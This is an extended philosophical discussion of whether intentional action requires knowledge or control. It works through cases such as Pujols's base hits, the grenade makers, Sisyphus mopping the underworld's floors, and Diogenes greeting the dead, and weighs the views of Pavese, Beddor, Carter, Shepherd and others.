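Pavese's argument is about people with a Gettiered belief about how to do something. But some people seem to act intentionally without even believing that they will succeed, as Davidson's carbon copier does. Pavese also gives an example from Carter. Mary arranges for a bomb to kill her uncle unless she wins a lottery with a trillion tickets. She buys a ticket and loses, and the bomb goes off. Many epistemologists deny that anyone can know just from the odds that a ticket will lose. If they are right, Mary does not know that her plan will work, but she still seems to kill her uncle intentionally.

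Pavese's solution is that Mary knew only that her plan was sufficiently likely to work. This relies on Sarah Moss's argument that even partial confidence can be knowledge. Pavese (2020) explains how in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*. Someone who is fairly confident that it will rain believes that rain is likely. This belief is true if rain is likely, and it is safe if the person could not easily have held it when rain was unlikely. It can also be Gettiered. On the revised view, anyone who does something intentionally knows, of some means, that they are sufficiently likely to succeed by using it. The likelihood required may vary from task to task, because the baseball player has only one chance in twenty.

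This makes the requirement much easier to meet. Kirley's dice player knows that the chance of winning is far better than the batter's chance of getting a hit, but winning is still luck. To exclude the dice player, Pavese would have to set a much higher standard for dice than for baseball. The obvious reason is that the batter's skill helps produce the hit, while nothing the dice player does affects which number comes up. But if setting the standard depends on skill, then skill, rather than knowledge of the odds, explains why only the batter succeeds intentionally. Cindy raises the same problem in the fair lottery, since she knows exactly how small her chance is.

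These examples don't refute the revised view, which requires only that the agent know the odds. But the view still rules out intentional action in some cases. When Bobby presses the button in the original case, his plan is not likely to work in the way he thinks it is, so he does not know that it is likely to work. Bob's belief that his method is likely to work is presumably as Gettiered as his belief that it will work, so the disagreement about him remains.

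The revised view also excludes skilled people who greatly underestimate themselves. In an example from Peacocke, someone holds a gun to Bill's head and tells him to shoot a basketball through the hoop. Bill thinks he has no chance, but every shot goes in. Pavese says that Bill intentionally aims and throws, but does not sink the shots intentionally. If Bill is an excellent player who has lost his nerve, the second claim is hard to accept, because the same skill produces his baskets on days when he is confident.

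### The grenade makers

Carter and Jesús Navarro describe two women, Ana and María, who work in a grenade factory during the Spanish Civil War. After years on the job, they discover that they have interpreted their ambiguous instructions differently. Only one of their methods can be right, but the battlefield is far away and nobody can tell them which. In fact Ana's grenades work and María's are duds. Both women now have doubts, but they have to keep working.

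Carter and Navarro think that Ana no longer knows that her method is a way to make grenades, but still knows how to make them, since her doubts do not affect her ability. Pavese replies that know-how goes with the ability to do something intentionally, and that Ana can no longer make grenades intentionally. If someone asked her to make one, she would not know what to do. She still knows how to carry out her usual procedure, and can do so intentionally, but she no longer knows that it produces grenades.

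Pavese thinks Ana differs from an Olympic gymnast who has doubts in the middle of a competition but still knows how to do her routine. Pavese's reason is that the gymnast can still do the routine intentionally on other occasions, whereas Ana cannot intentionally make a grenade on any occasion until she finds out whose method is right.

Pavese's verdict on Ana is hard to reconcile with the view that knowing the odds can be enough. Ana knows that one of the two methods works and has no more reason to trust María's than her own, so she can put her chance of success at about one half, ten times the baseball player's. If she keeps using her usual method, hoping it is the right one, and her grenades work, it is unclear why she has not made them intentionally. Pavese could set a higher standard for making grenades than for batting. But without an independent way to set that standard, we would have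 to decide whether Ana acts intentionally before we could say whether her chance of success was high enough.

### The paralysed hand

An example from Setiya raises the same issue for the simplest actions. Mary's arm was paralysed for some time. It has healed, but she doesn't believe that it has or that she can clench her fist. She tries anyway, and her fist closes. Setiya thinks she clenches it intentionally.

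In *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, Pavese denies this. She argues that intending to do something and succeeding by a normal causal route is not always enough for intentional action, as the case of Fred, who guessed the reactor code, shows. But Fred would almost always have typed the wrong code, while Mary's fist would close almost every time she tried. Pavese adds that we can use our simplest actions as parts of a plan, and that Mary could not plan to clench her fist twice if she didn't believe she could do it once. But Mary could plan to try twice without believing that she could clench her fist. In *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, Pavese instead suggests that someone in Mary's position knows that she might succeed. This works if Mary merely doubts that her hand has healed, but not if she is sure that it is still paralysed.

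In a Gettiered form of the case, Mary does believe that her hand has healed, because her doctor mixed up two scans and showed her one of another patient's healthy hand. Her belief that she can clench her fist is justified and true, but it is not knowledge. She decides to clench it and does so, just as other people do. On Setiya's view this is intentional, and it is hard to see why the mix-up should matter. If Pavese's third premise applies to such simple actions, it implies that her success is too lucky. But her hand really has healed, so she would succeed in nearly all similar situations.

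Pavese and colleagues avoid this problem by not applying the Knowledge Hypothesis to the simplest actions. In *Practical Knowledge First*, Pavese (2022) instead proposes that a simple action is its own means. On this view, to clench her fist intentionally, Mary need only know that she is clenching it, provided she thinks of the action in a practical way that enables her to do it. She may well know this despite the mix-up, because she can feel her fingers closing.

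The same paper gives a new answer to cases in which success is unlikely. It no longer requires people to know how likely their means are to work. They need only know that they are doing one thing in order to do another, and know this because they know how to do the second. The carbon copier knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies. But Fred also knows that he is typing digits in order to shut down the reactor, and Bobby knows that he is pressing the button in order to kill his uncle. Knowing one's purpose cannot explain why Fred and Bobby don't succeed intentionally. Only the requirement of know-how can exclude them, so the answer depends heavily on what know-how is.

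### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

Intellectualists hold that know-how consists at least partly in knowledge of facts. Pavese argues for this view from the connection between know-how and intentional action. Philosophers on both sides mostly accept that people know how to do the things they do intentionally. If doing something intentionally also requires knowing some means of doing it, then anyone who does it intentionally has both know-how and knowledge of facts. Pavese thinks the best explanation is that the know-how consists at least partly in this knowledge. But the two might go together because know-how is an ability that usually gives people such knowledge, as when being able to swim gives swimmers knowledge of how they swim.

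If Bob flies intentionally, and therefore knows how to fly, intellectualists have a problem, because he does not seem to know the relevant facts. Stanley responds by granting that Bob flies intentionally but denying that he knows how. He compares Bob to a man in another of Setiya's examples, who has no idea how to defuse a bomb but does so by cutting a wire at random. Setiya thinks this man defuses the bomb intentionally. Cath replies that many philosophers would deny this, and that Bob, unlike the man, has a true belief about what will work.

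Cath once used such cases to argue against intellectualism, but now thinks that intellectualists can accept them if they change their view of knowledge. Cath proposes that knowing how to do something is having a true belief about a way of doing it, where this belief can reliably guide one in doing it intentionally. Such a belief counts as practical knowledge even if the person acquired it by luck. Assuming that Bobby's device would not have worked without the satellite, his belief does not count, because he could not rely on it to set off the bomb.

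Another of Cath's examples is Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from a manual whose author deliberately filled it with false instructions. Because of a printing error, the page on light bulbs in his copy is correct. Cath thinks Charlie knows how to change a light bulb. Pavese objects, following Jack Marley-Payne, that it sounds contradictory to say that Charlie knows how to change the bulb but does not know that he needs to unscrew it. But this is evidence only that he has both kinds of knowledge or neither. Pavese would say he has neither, while Cath can say he has both.

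## Is control enough without knowledge?

Philosophers who disagree about know-how mostly agree that people control what they do intentionally. Beddor and Pavese call this shared premise the Control Constraint. They think control is a kind of knowledge, so anyone who accepts the premise must also accept that intentional action requires knowledge. Shepherd and Carter accept the premise but don't think this follows, because they think people can control an action even when they fail at it too often to know that they are succeeding.

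### Control as a kind of knowledge

Beddor and Pavese argue as follows:

1. Whoever does something intentionally is in control of doing it.
2. Someone is in control of doing something at a given time if and only if they know at that time that they are doing it, and know this in virtue of exercising their knowledge of how to do it.
3. So whoever does something intentionally knows that they are doing it, in virtue of knowing how to do it.

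The second step is their Epistemic Theory of Control, and the conclusion is the Epistemic Condition. The argument needs only half of the theory, the claim that control requires this knowledge. A single case in which someone controls an action without knowing that they are performing it would therefore refute the theory. If the action were also intentional, the case would refute the Epistemic Condition too.

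The theory has plausible implications for familiar cases. Ryle's clown is in control of his tumbling and the clumsy person is not, because only the clown uses his knowledge of how to tumble to know what he is doing. Fred, who guesses the reactor code, is not in control either, because he knows neither that he is typing the correct code nor how to type it.

A simpler explanation of these cases could be that people control an action when they can adjust it to keep it going to plan. Beddor and Pavese reply that this may not be a rival theory. To adjust an action, a person must monitor it, and it is natural to think that monitoring an action successfully is just knowing what one is doing.

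That last step is open to doubt. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, discuss a patient, D.F., who had great difficulty recognising shapes and sometimes took horizontal things for vertical. But when researchers asked her to post a card through a slot, she began turning it the right way while her hand was still rising, although she apparently did not know how the slot was tilted. Carter and Shepherd do not rest their argument on her, because philosophers dispute whether she had the information in some other form. She also presumably knew that she was posting a card. Darts players pose a simpler problem for the monitoring argument. They can't adjust a dart once they have let go of it, but good players have some control over where it lands.

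A critic might instead say that successful monitoring requires only a justified true belief about what one is doing. Beddor and Pavese answer with an example. Artemis sees what looks like a deer, aims expertly and shoots. The arrow goes through what is actually a papier-mâché model, good enough to fool anyone, and hits a real deer that happens to be standing behind it. Artemis has a justified true belief that she is shooting a deer, but the belief is Gettiered. She intentionally shoots at what looks like a deer, yet she hits a real one by accident. According to Beddor and Pavese, she is not in control of shooting a deer because she does not know that she is shooting one.

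The story is good evidence that control requires more than justified true belief, but weaker evidence that the extra requirement is knowledge. Deer seldom stand directly behind models of deer, so shooting at the model would nearly always have failed. A philosopher who explains control by skill and reliability can therefore agree that Artemis had no control over hitting a deer.

### A hitter who usually fails

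Shepherd and Carter think Davidson's carbon copier is a poor counterexample because Davidson left unclear how much control the man has. They instead choose someone who obviously has control, the baseball player Albert Pujols, who was probably the best hitter in the game between 2001 and 2011. A batter stands 60 feet 6 inches from a pitcher who often throws at 80 to 100 miles an hour. To get a base hit, he must hit the ball where the fielders cannot stop him from reaching first base.

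In 2003 Pujols batted .359, which means he got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official at-bats (these exclude walks). He got 212 hits in about 590 at-bats, so about 380 ended without a hit. The average player that year batted .263 and would have got about 155 hits from the same number of at-bats. Luck could hardly explain a difference of 57 hits, so Pujols must have had more control than the average player.

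Suppose Pujols swings superbly in one at-bat, believes as he swings that he is getting a hit, and gets one. Shepherd and Carter think he gets the hit intentionally but does not know, as he swings, that he is getting it. If he formed the same belief in every at-bat, he would be wrong nearly two times in three.

Shepherd and Carter first consider home runs, which Pujols hit in only 7.3 per cent of his at-bats that year. Someone might object that home runs are too rare to be intentional. They themselves are reluctant to say that a golfer makes a hole in one intentionally, since the odds against it are about 3,000 to one even for a professional. Base hits are common enough to avoid this objection.

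They conclude that intentional action is compatible with more failure in similar situations than knowledge is. If they are right, there should be counterexamples wherever skilled people succeed fairly often but far from always. The table gives some of their figures, with Kirley's dice player for comparison.

| Success | Successes per 100 attempts | Does skill affect the rate? |
|---|---|---|
| A professional golfer makes a hole in one | About 0.03 | Yes |
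| An average hitter gets a base hit (2003) | 26 | Yes |
| A professional golfer sinks a 12-foot putt | About 30 | Yes |
| Pujols gets a base hit (2003) | 36 | Yes |
| A professional golfer sinks an 8-foot putt | A little over 50 | Yes |
| A footballer scores from a penalty kick | About 75 | Yes |
| A dice player avoids the number they named | 83 | No |

The 12-foot putt is a better example for Shepherd and Carter than the penalty. A golfer who believed that every such putt was going in would be wrong more often than right, while a penalty taker with the same confidence would be right three times in four. On Pritchard's definition, a safe belief need only be true in *most* similar situations, so the penalty taker's belief would count as safe. Shepherd and Carter need a stricter standard to deny that the penalty taker knows the shot will go in.

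Shepherd and Carter consider the objection that knowledge may not require safety. Ernest Sosa holds that a true belief is knowledge if it results from a competence that is highly reliable in normal conditions. They guess that "highly reliable" means something close to 90 per cent, which would exclude penalty takers as well as Pujols. Other philosophers hold that to know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives. The most obvious alternative to getting a hit is hitting the ball to a fielder, and Pujols can't rule this out even as his bat meets the ball.

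Control takes more than frequent success, as the last row of the table shows. Kirley's dice player wins more than twice as often as Pujols gets a hit, but wins by luck. Shepherd and Carter say that control comes from capacities people have usually trained, and that it reduces the role of luck. They add that the standard varies with the task. Someone who falls off a bicycle four times in ten cannot ride one, but a hitter who fails six times in ten is superb. Pavese's view that knowing the odds can be enough needs a standard that varies in a similar way, so neither side can object to the other on this point.

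### Could Pujols know that he is getting a hit?

Defenders of a knowledge condition could say that Pujols intentionally swings the bat and tries for a hit, but does not get the hit intentionally. Shepherd and Carter think it would follow that no major-league player has ever got a hit intentionally. The same would be true of many things people do at home, such as cracking an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl, or shaving a rough patch of skin without drawing blood. If such examples are as common as they seem, Schwenkler is wrong to think that exceptions to Anscombe's principle are very unusual.

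Defenders could instead say that Pujols does know. Shepherd and Carter allow that he might on occasion, if he sees a pitch early and knows exactly how to deal with it. Defenders could try to extend this to all his hits by counting situations as similar only if they involve the same pitch and the same swing, since he gets a hit in nearly all of those. But whether a belief is safe also depends on how the person forms it. If Pujols believes that he is getting a hit whenever a swing feels right, he forms this belief in the same way as many false ones. To know, he would have to be able to tell the successful swings from the others while making them.

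Pujols may learn that he is getting a base hit while he is still getting it. He has not finished until he reaches first base, and as he runs he may see the ball land out of everyone's reach. Beddor and Pavese say something similar about a variant of Setiya's paralysed hand, in which a doctor reads the wrong charts but happens to be right about when the patient will recover. Once the patient starts clenching the hand, the feeling in it provides the missing knowledge. But spectators can also see the ball land, and what Pujols learns as he runs does not come from his knowledge of how to hit. He also lacks this knowledge while he is swinging, which is when he exercises most of his control.

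### Does practical knowledge escape the argument?

Followers of Anscombe may object that this argument applies only to speculative knowledge, since a person with practical knowledge is not predicting where a ball will land. Shepherd and Carter reply by examining recent defenders' accounts of practical knowledge.

According to Will Small, people who act intentionally know what they are doing, why and how. This includes knowing that they will succeed, in the sense that success will be no accident, while failure would be. The claim about failure does not fit Pujols. Someone who is hit by a car while crossing a road fails to get across because of an accident. But if Pujols hits a ball straight to a fielder, his failure need not be an accident, because even the best hitters make outs most of the time.

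Kim Frost treats practical knowledge as a capacity both to act for reasons and to know what one is doing. On this view, people exercise it perfectly when they succeed and imperfectly when they make a mistake. Shepherd and Carter object that people can fail without making any mistake. Pujols might swing the same way twice and get a hit only once. If we call only the successful swing a perfect exercise of his capacity, we are describing the result, not anything he did better.

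Shepherd and Carter think their opponents' picture of agency suits an angel, whose success is nearly guaranteed, better than an animal that has to take risks. They leave open whether intentional action requires people to know what they are doing under some description. Pujols, for example, knows he is swinging a bat. But this requirement is only Davidson's weaker one, and they regard it as a significant concession.

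### Control without knowing that one is succeeding

Carter and Shepherd (2023) suspect that the Epistemic Theory of Control is circular. In the earlier example, a man means to knock over a glass and does so because his plan makes his hand shake. He knows how to knock over a glass, and he may know that he is knocking one over. Beddor and Pavese say that he lacks control because he does not know this by exercising his know-how. But exercising know-how seems to involve carrying out an intention in the right way. The most natural account of the right way is that the person is in control, so the theory would be using control to explain control.

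Carter and Shepherd describe a way to avoid this circularity. Sosa says that some successes "manifest" a person's competence, and he treats this relation as too basic to define. Beddor and Pavese could use this relation to explain what exercising know-how is, but manifestation would then seem to explain everything that control was supposed to explain.

Carter and Shepherd also take a counterexample from Sosa. Trainee pilots wake up strapped into cockpits and cannot tell whether they are in a plane or a simulator. One trainee, Simone, is in a real plane and shoots her targets accurately. She seems to control her shots, but she does not know that she is hitting real targets, because she could easily have been in a simulator. In their revised story of Artemis, she sees ten real deer, picks one and hits it, unaware that invisible force fields protect the other nine. She too seems to control her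 shot, though she is in much the same position as the man who happens to look at the only real barn.

Beddor and Pavese could deny that Simone and Artemis have control. Carter and Shepherd reply that people would then lose control far too easily. A woman who has danced the macarena hundreds of times would not be in control of her steps if, on the other side of the world, a maniac was tossing a coin to decide whether to blow up the planet. They admit that the explosion would destroy the dancer rather than interfere with her control, so they add another example. A drug has paralysed and numbed a patient's hand. The patient believes, for no good reason, that the drug will wear off by noon, though it usually lasts much longer. It does wear off by then, and at noon the patient makes a fist without looking.

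Beddor and Pavese say that if their own patient also felt nothing, it would be less clear that the clenching was intentional. Carter and Shepherd find this hard to accept, since people who have permanently lost the feeling in their hands can still clench them on purpose. But such people usually watch their hands, which gives them a source of knowledge this patient lacks.

The other reply is that Simone and Artemis do know. This requires denying that knowledge must be safe, as some epistemologists do. Carter and Shepherd answer that they do not need these two cases, because frequent failure causes the same problem on almost any theory of knowledge. They cite two athletes who were among the best in the world but failed more often than they succeeded. The footballer Megan Rapinoe put 48 per cent of her shots on target (not counting penalties), and Justin Rose led professional golf's PGA Tour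 by sinking 43 per cent of his putts from 10 to 15 feet.

### Can defenders require less?

Beddor and Pavese mention a weaker theory that might deal with such cases. On this theory, to be in control of doing something, a person need only know that they are taking a possible means to it, and know this by exercising their knowledge of how to do it. Pujols meets this condition because he knows that he is swinging the bat.

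Carter and Shepherd reply that the means can be risky too. Rapinoe may try to score by putting a certain spin on the ball but get the spin right only 65 per cent of the time. If we say that she at least knows she is kicking the ball, they answer that even an action this simple could go wrong often enough to rule out knowledge. They concede that kicking is not the most natural example, and it is hard to think of a skilled player who doesn't know she is swinging her leg.

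A more serious problem is that the weaker theory no longer explains the original deer case. Artemis knows, by using her skill as a hunter, that she is releasing an arrow, which is a possible means of shooting a deer. So the weaker theory implies that she is in control of shooting a deer, which Beddor and Pavese wanted to deny.

The theory Pavese and Beddor propose in *Skills as Knowledge* might do better. It holds that in both skilled and intentional action, the agent's knowledge of the means guides what they do. Artemis does not know that shooting at the figure in front of her is a way to hit a deer, whereas Pujols knows how to go about getting a hit. The theory separates the two cases correctly, but it relies on the Knowledge Hypothesis. It does not support the Epistemic Condition, because it does not require Pujols to know that he is getting a hit.

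In *Easy Practical Knowledge*, Kearl and Carter take a middle position. They argue that using a skill is enough, without observation, to justify people in certain beliefs about what they are doing. But these beliefs may not amount to knowledge when people act intentionally in surroundings where they could easily be wrong. This account fits Simone better than Pujols. Only her surroundings keep Simone from knowing what she is doing, whereas a 36 per cent chance hardly justifies Pujols in believing that he is getting a hit.

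### Does control require know-how?

Perhaps Pujols needs only to know how to get a hit. Carter and Shepherd ask whether this know-how is general or specific to the situation. They imagine a hitter called Ichiro who bats .350 against left-handers throwing fastballs but only .150 against anything else. When he gets a hit off a left-hander's fastball, he is in control. But he does not know how to hit in general, just as someone who has learned one question and its answer in Finnish does not know how to speak Finnish.

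So the know-how would have to be specific. Carter and Shepherd think that if know-how is an ability, specific know-how is most plausibly the same thing as control, and so cannot explain it. Their objection is therefore only to theories on which know-how is knowledge of facts.

They offer another case against these theories. Ichiro is playing with friends when a new pitcher throws underarm, as in softball. He has no idea whether his usual method will work, but he uses it anyway and hits the first pitch. He did not know beforehand that his method was a way to hit the pitch, because he did not believe that it was. Still, given his attention and reflexes, the hit was not a fluke. Pavese could say that Ichiro knew his method had some chance of working. But a poor hitter could have known that too, so this knowledge does not explain why Ichiro's success was more than luck.

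Carter and Shepherd suggest that control explains know-how, not the other way round. In their example, Jim has heard of three routes up a climbing wall and believes he can manage all of them, but two are too hard for him. He knows how to climb the wall only by the third route, apparently because it is the only one on which he has enough control. This shows that what people know how to do depends partly on their abilities, but not that Jim could control his climb without knowing a route. His beliefs that he can manage the other two routes are false, so nobody would count them as knowledge anyway.

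### Shepherd's account of control

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, explains control without mentioning knowledge. In his view, people have control when they can repeatedly make their behaviour match their plans, even if the circumstances change somewhat. He gives the example of Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, exactly as he intended. Frankie lacks control because he could not do it again.

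We measure someone's control by choosing a suitable range of circumstances in which they act on a plan, and deciding how closely the result must match the plan to count as success. Their degree of control is the proportion of those circumstances in which they succeed. Suppose Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times, so his control by these three standards is 0.11, 0.46 and 0.82 respectively. These figures may change if we consider only circumstances in which he is tired or distracted, so Shepherd does not think there is always a single answer to how much control someone has.

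To judge whether Bill exercises control in a particular throw, we consider the actual circumstances and how they might have varied. He exercises control if his plan helps to cause the throw, the result is normal for him in such circumstances, and it comes about in a way that produces such results often enough. An action is intentional if the person exercises enough control in carrying out a good plan, meaning a reliable way of doing that action.

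Shepherd offers this as a solution to the problem of deviant causal chains. Imagine an angel balanced on the head of a pin so that any movement will make it fall. If the angel plans simply to fall, Shepherd accepts that whatever movement results from this plan makes it fall in a non-deviant way. The same seems to follow for Davidson's climber if his grip is so weak that any movement would loosen it and his plan is just to let go somehow. But it is hard to believe that he would be in control when his nerves made him drop the other man.

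Shepherd argues that a good plan can even depend on a mistake. Harriet, a high jumper, always sees the bar as higher than it is, so she jumps hard enough to clear it. If she saw it correctly, she would clear it less often. But her mistake is about the height of the bar, and she may still know from experience that jumping this hard will get her over it, so she is not a counterexample to the Knowledge Hypothesis.

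Another example is more direct but more doubtful. Dan and Dave are sprinters with the same training and the same beliefs about how to run, and neither has ever learned his times. Each sets out to run 100 metres fast. Dan finishes in 9.92 seconds and Dave in 10.06. Shepherd thinks that Dan intentionally runs it in under ten seconds without knowing it. One could equally say that Dan intentionally runs fast and that his time is a fact about the run that he is unaware of, as Davidson is unaware of the prowler outside his house.

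Dice are the hardest case for Shepherd's account. In an example from Mele and Moser, Mike wins twenty dollars unless he rolls a double six, and he rolls a seven. Two fair dice avoid a double six 35 times in 36, about 97 per cent of the time (Shepherd puts it at 92), so by Shepherd's measure Mike has a great deal of control. Mele and Moser say he has none, because he cannot influence which sides land face up. Shepherd admits that his view is counterintuitive here, but compares Mike to Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash can sometimes improve his chances by taking a breath or concentrating, but even after doing all he can, he may still miss through no fault of his own.

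One might say that people do something intentionally only if they can raise their chances of success, as Nash can and Mike can't. Joshua Gert objects that someone can kill intentionally by setting off a device that has a 92 per cent chance of killing, even if they can't change that chance. Requiring knowledge would not distinguish this killer from Mike either, since both may know the exact odds.

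Shepherd's account conflicts most clearly with the Knowledge Hypothesis when an agent succeeds reliably but doesn't know why. Robin, an expert archer, shoots around a bend at a target he cannot see. The wind blows his arrow off course, but it grazes a tree that puts it back on course. Sosa denies that Robin hits the target intentionally. Shepherd thinks Robin does hit it intentionally if this would happen every time, and that we hesitate only because we imagine that the wind could easily have blown differently. By the same reasoning, Bobby kills his uncle intentionally if the satellite's frequency is fixed, even though he doesn't know a satellite is involved.

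## Can an agent always know that they are acting intentionally?

Pujols and the carbon copier are counterexamples to a knowledge condition only if they act intentionally, which defenders of the condition can deny. Piñeros Glasscock wanted an objection that does not depend on whether particular successes are intentional. He adapted Timothy Williamson's argument that people cannot always know even whether they feel cold. He used it against the Practical Knowledge Principle, the claim that anyone who is intentionally doing something knows that they are intentionally doing it.

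### Luminous conditions

Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are in it. The definition requires only being in a position to know, because people can be distracted. Someone who is in a position to know something, and does all they can to find out, does know it. Having hands is not luminous, because, as Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained*, someone blind and paralysed might have hands without being in a position to know it. Being in pain and feeling cold are better candidates, because it seems that people need only pay attention to find out whether they are in these conditions.

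In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argued that almost no conditions are luminous, apart from trivial ones such as existing. He imagined someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Suppose that at the last moment she feels cold, she believes that she does. Her belief is true, but a millisecond later she will no longer feel cold, and she cannot tell the difference between how she feels at the two moments. Williamson concluded that her belief is not knowledge, because she could too easily have been wrong. So she feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

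This reasoning relies on the margin-for-error principle that a person knows they are in a condition only if they are also in it in all sufficiently similar cases. For example, someone who can judge a tree's height only to the nearest metre cannot know by looking that a 10.01-metre tree is taller than ten metres.

The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. If removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, a single grain must be a heap. But the margin principle allows a person to feel cold at one moment and not at the next. It implies only that, at her last moment of feeling cold, she does not know that she feels cold.

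### Mopping until midnight

In Piñeros Glasscock's story, Hades, the ruler of the underworld, tells Sisyphus to mop the floors instead of pushing a rock up a hill for ever, as he does in Greek myth. Sisyphus must use water from the river Acheron, which is perfectly clean at noon but slowly gets dirtier, and by midnight is much dirtier than the floors. Hades will punish him if he stops while the water is still clean enough to clean the floors, or if he continues once it is dirtier than they are. On some days Sisyphus defies him and mops until midnight. At noon he is sure that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, but he gradually loses confidence, and by midnight he is sure that he is making them dirtier.

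Piñeros Glasscock divides the day into milliseconds, but the argument is easier to follow with 720 steps of one minute. In one minute the water changes too little for Sisyphus to notice. So, by the margin principle, if he knows at one minute that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he is still intentionally cleaning them at the next. The argument then runs as follows:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors. (From the story.)
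2. At noon, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them. (From 1 and the Practical Knowledge Principle.)
3. At 12:01, he is intentionally cleaning them. (From 2 and the margin principle.)
4. At 12:01, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them. (From 3 and the Practical Knowledge Principle.)
5. At 12:02, he is intentionally cleaning them. (From 4 and the margin principle.)

Applying each principle 720 times leads to the conclusion that Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight. By then he is only spreading filth, so at least one of the two principles must be false. Piñeros Glasscock rejects the Practical Knowledge Principle.

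Piñeros Glasscock chose the details of the story to rule out some easy replies. Sisyphus mops skilfully and knows that he does, so he has the know-how that the argument from unfinished processes requires. He concentrates on his work all day, so his lack of knowledge is not due to distraction. A defender might say that Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors at midnight but not succeeding, just as someone can be crossing a road without ever reaching the other side. Piñeros Glasscock answers that if a friend said she was cleaning her flat with mud, he would think she was joking or had gone mad.

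### The last minutes of cleaning

Beddor and Pavese's Epistemic Condition requires Sisyphus to know only that he is cleaning the floors. If we use it in place of the stronger principle, the argument stops after three steps:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. At noon, he knows that he is cleaning them. (From 1 and the Epistemic Condition.)
3. At 12:01, he is cleaning them. (From 2 and the margin principle.)

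The Epistemic Condition applies only to what people do intentionally. To apply it again, we would need to know that Sisyphus is *intentionally* cleaning the floors at 12:01, and this does not follow. Carter and Shepherd, who reject the Epistemic Condition on other grounds, agree that the argument does not refute it.

Suppose that 9:00 p.m. is the last minute at which the water is clean enough, and that Sisyphus knows whatever the margin principle allows him to know. Beddor and Pavese would then have to describe the end of his cleaning like this:

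| Time | Is he cleaning? | Does he know that he is cleaning? | Is he cleaning intentionally? | Does he know that he is cleaning intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:58 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8:59 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9:00 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 9:01 | No | No | No | No |

At 8:59 the Practical Knowledge Principle fails and the Epistemic Condition holds. At 9:00 Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors, but Beddor and Pavese hold that he is no longer doing so intentionally, because he does not know that he is cleaning them.

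The description is consistent, but its implication about 9:00 is hard to believe. Sisyphus is mopping with the same skill and for the same purpose as a minute earlier, and the floors are still getting cleaner. The only relevant difference is that the water is about to become too dirty. In practice, he would probably be unsure for much longer than a minute. If he cannot tell whether the water is still clean enough during the last hour that it is, the Epistemic Condition implies that he does not intentionally clean anything in that hour. He is then much like the skilled carbon copier, who succeeds while doubting that he is succeeding.

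### Diogenes greets the dead

Anscombe thought that people can offend someone or drop something intentionally or unintentionally, but can only greet, hire or marry someone intentionally. Philosophers call acts of the second kind essentially intentional. Piñeros Glasscock says in a footnote that the existence of these acts would be enough for his objection. Beddor and Pavese work out how such acts would threaten the Epistemic Condition.

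In their story, the philosopher Diogenes arrives in the underworld and gets the job of greeting new souls, who step off the ferry one minute apart. At 9 a.m. he greets the first one heartily. He gets more and more tired, by 3 p.m. he barely smiles, and at midnight he does not greet the last soul at all. If greeting is essentially intentional, the argument works again:

1. At 9:00, Diogenes greets someone.
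2. So he greets them intentionally. (Greeting is essentially intentional.)
3. So he knows that he is greeting them. (Epistemic Condition.)
4. So at 9:01, he greets someone. (Margin principle.)

Because his greeting at 9:01 must be intentional too, we can repeat these steps until we conclude that he greets someone at midnight, when in the story he greets nobody. Anyone who accepts the margin principle must therefore give up either the Epistemic Condition or, as Beddor and Pavese do, the claim that some acts are essentially intentional.

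Beddor and Pavese argue that people can perform any act by luck, and that an act performed by luck is not under the person's control and so not intentional. In their main example, a traveller named Glen asks a taxi driver how the locals greet each other. They wave with the right hand, and waving with the left is offensive, but the driver mischievously tells him the opposite. The next day Glen sees an acquaintance and means to wave with his left hand, but he mixes up left and right, as he often does, and waves with his right. The acquaintance smiles and returns the greeting. Glen has greeted him, since he meant to and the acquaintance took the wave as a greeting. But Glen would have insulted him if he had not mixed up his hands, and he did not know how to greet people there. Beddor and Pavese conclude that Glen did not greet him intentionally.

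They replace Anscombe's notion with that of an intention-entailing act, which people perform only with an accompanying intention but may still perform unintentionally. Glen intended to greet his acquaintance, so greeting may be such an act. They think this weaker notion can serve most of the purposes for which philosophers wanted the stronger one. Jonathan Bennett, for instance, observed that someone who dangles a hook in the water and happens to snare a fish has not necessarily been fishing. This shows that fishing requires a certain intention, but not that people always fish intentionally. Some of Anscombe's examples, such as marrying, may not require even an intention. The plot of Wilkie Collins's novel *Man and Wife* depends on whether a woman has accidentally married an acquaintance by spending a night under the same roof.

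Glen's case is a convincing example of unintentional greeting. Beddor and Pavese's argument about hunting is weaker. They say that Artemis, who shot a real deer only by luck, succeeds in hunting a deer, but not intentionally. But a person can hunt all day and catch nothing. Artemis was hunting on purpose from the start, so hunting may be essentially intentional even if killing a deer is not.

Glen's case also does not save the Epistemic Condition from the story of Diogenes. The argument reaches midnight as long as Diogenes greets intentionally whenever he greets someone *that day*, even if other people sometimes greet unintentionally, and he does not mix up his hands or misunderstand the custom. The same applies to Sisyphus, and Beddor and Pavese acknowledge in a footnote that the contradiction would follow if his cleaning remained intentional. They therefore have to say that Diogenes greets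 at least one soul unintentionally. That may be right if he is too tired to tell whether his grimace still counts as a greeting. It is harder to accept if he means the grimace as a greeting and the soul takes it as one.

### Is acting intentionally itself intentional?

In *Essentially Intentional Action*, Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis defend the existence of essentially intentional acts without relying on Anscombe's list. They grant that people may be able to greet each other unintentionally, but argue that nobody can *intentionally greet* someone without doing that intentionally. More generally, they hold that whenever a person does something intentionally, doing it intentionally is also something that person does intentionally.

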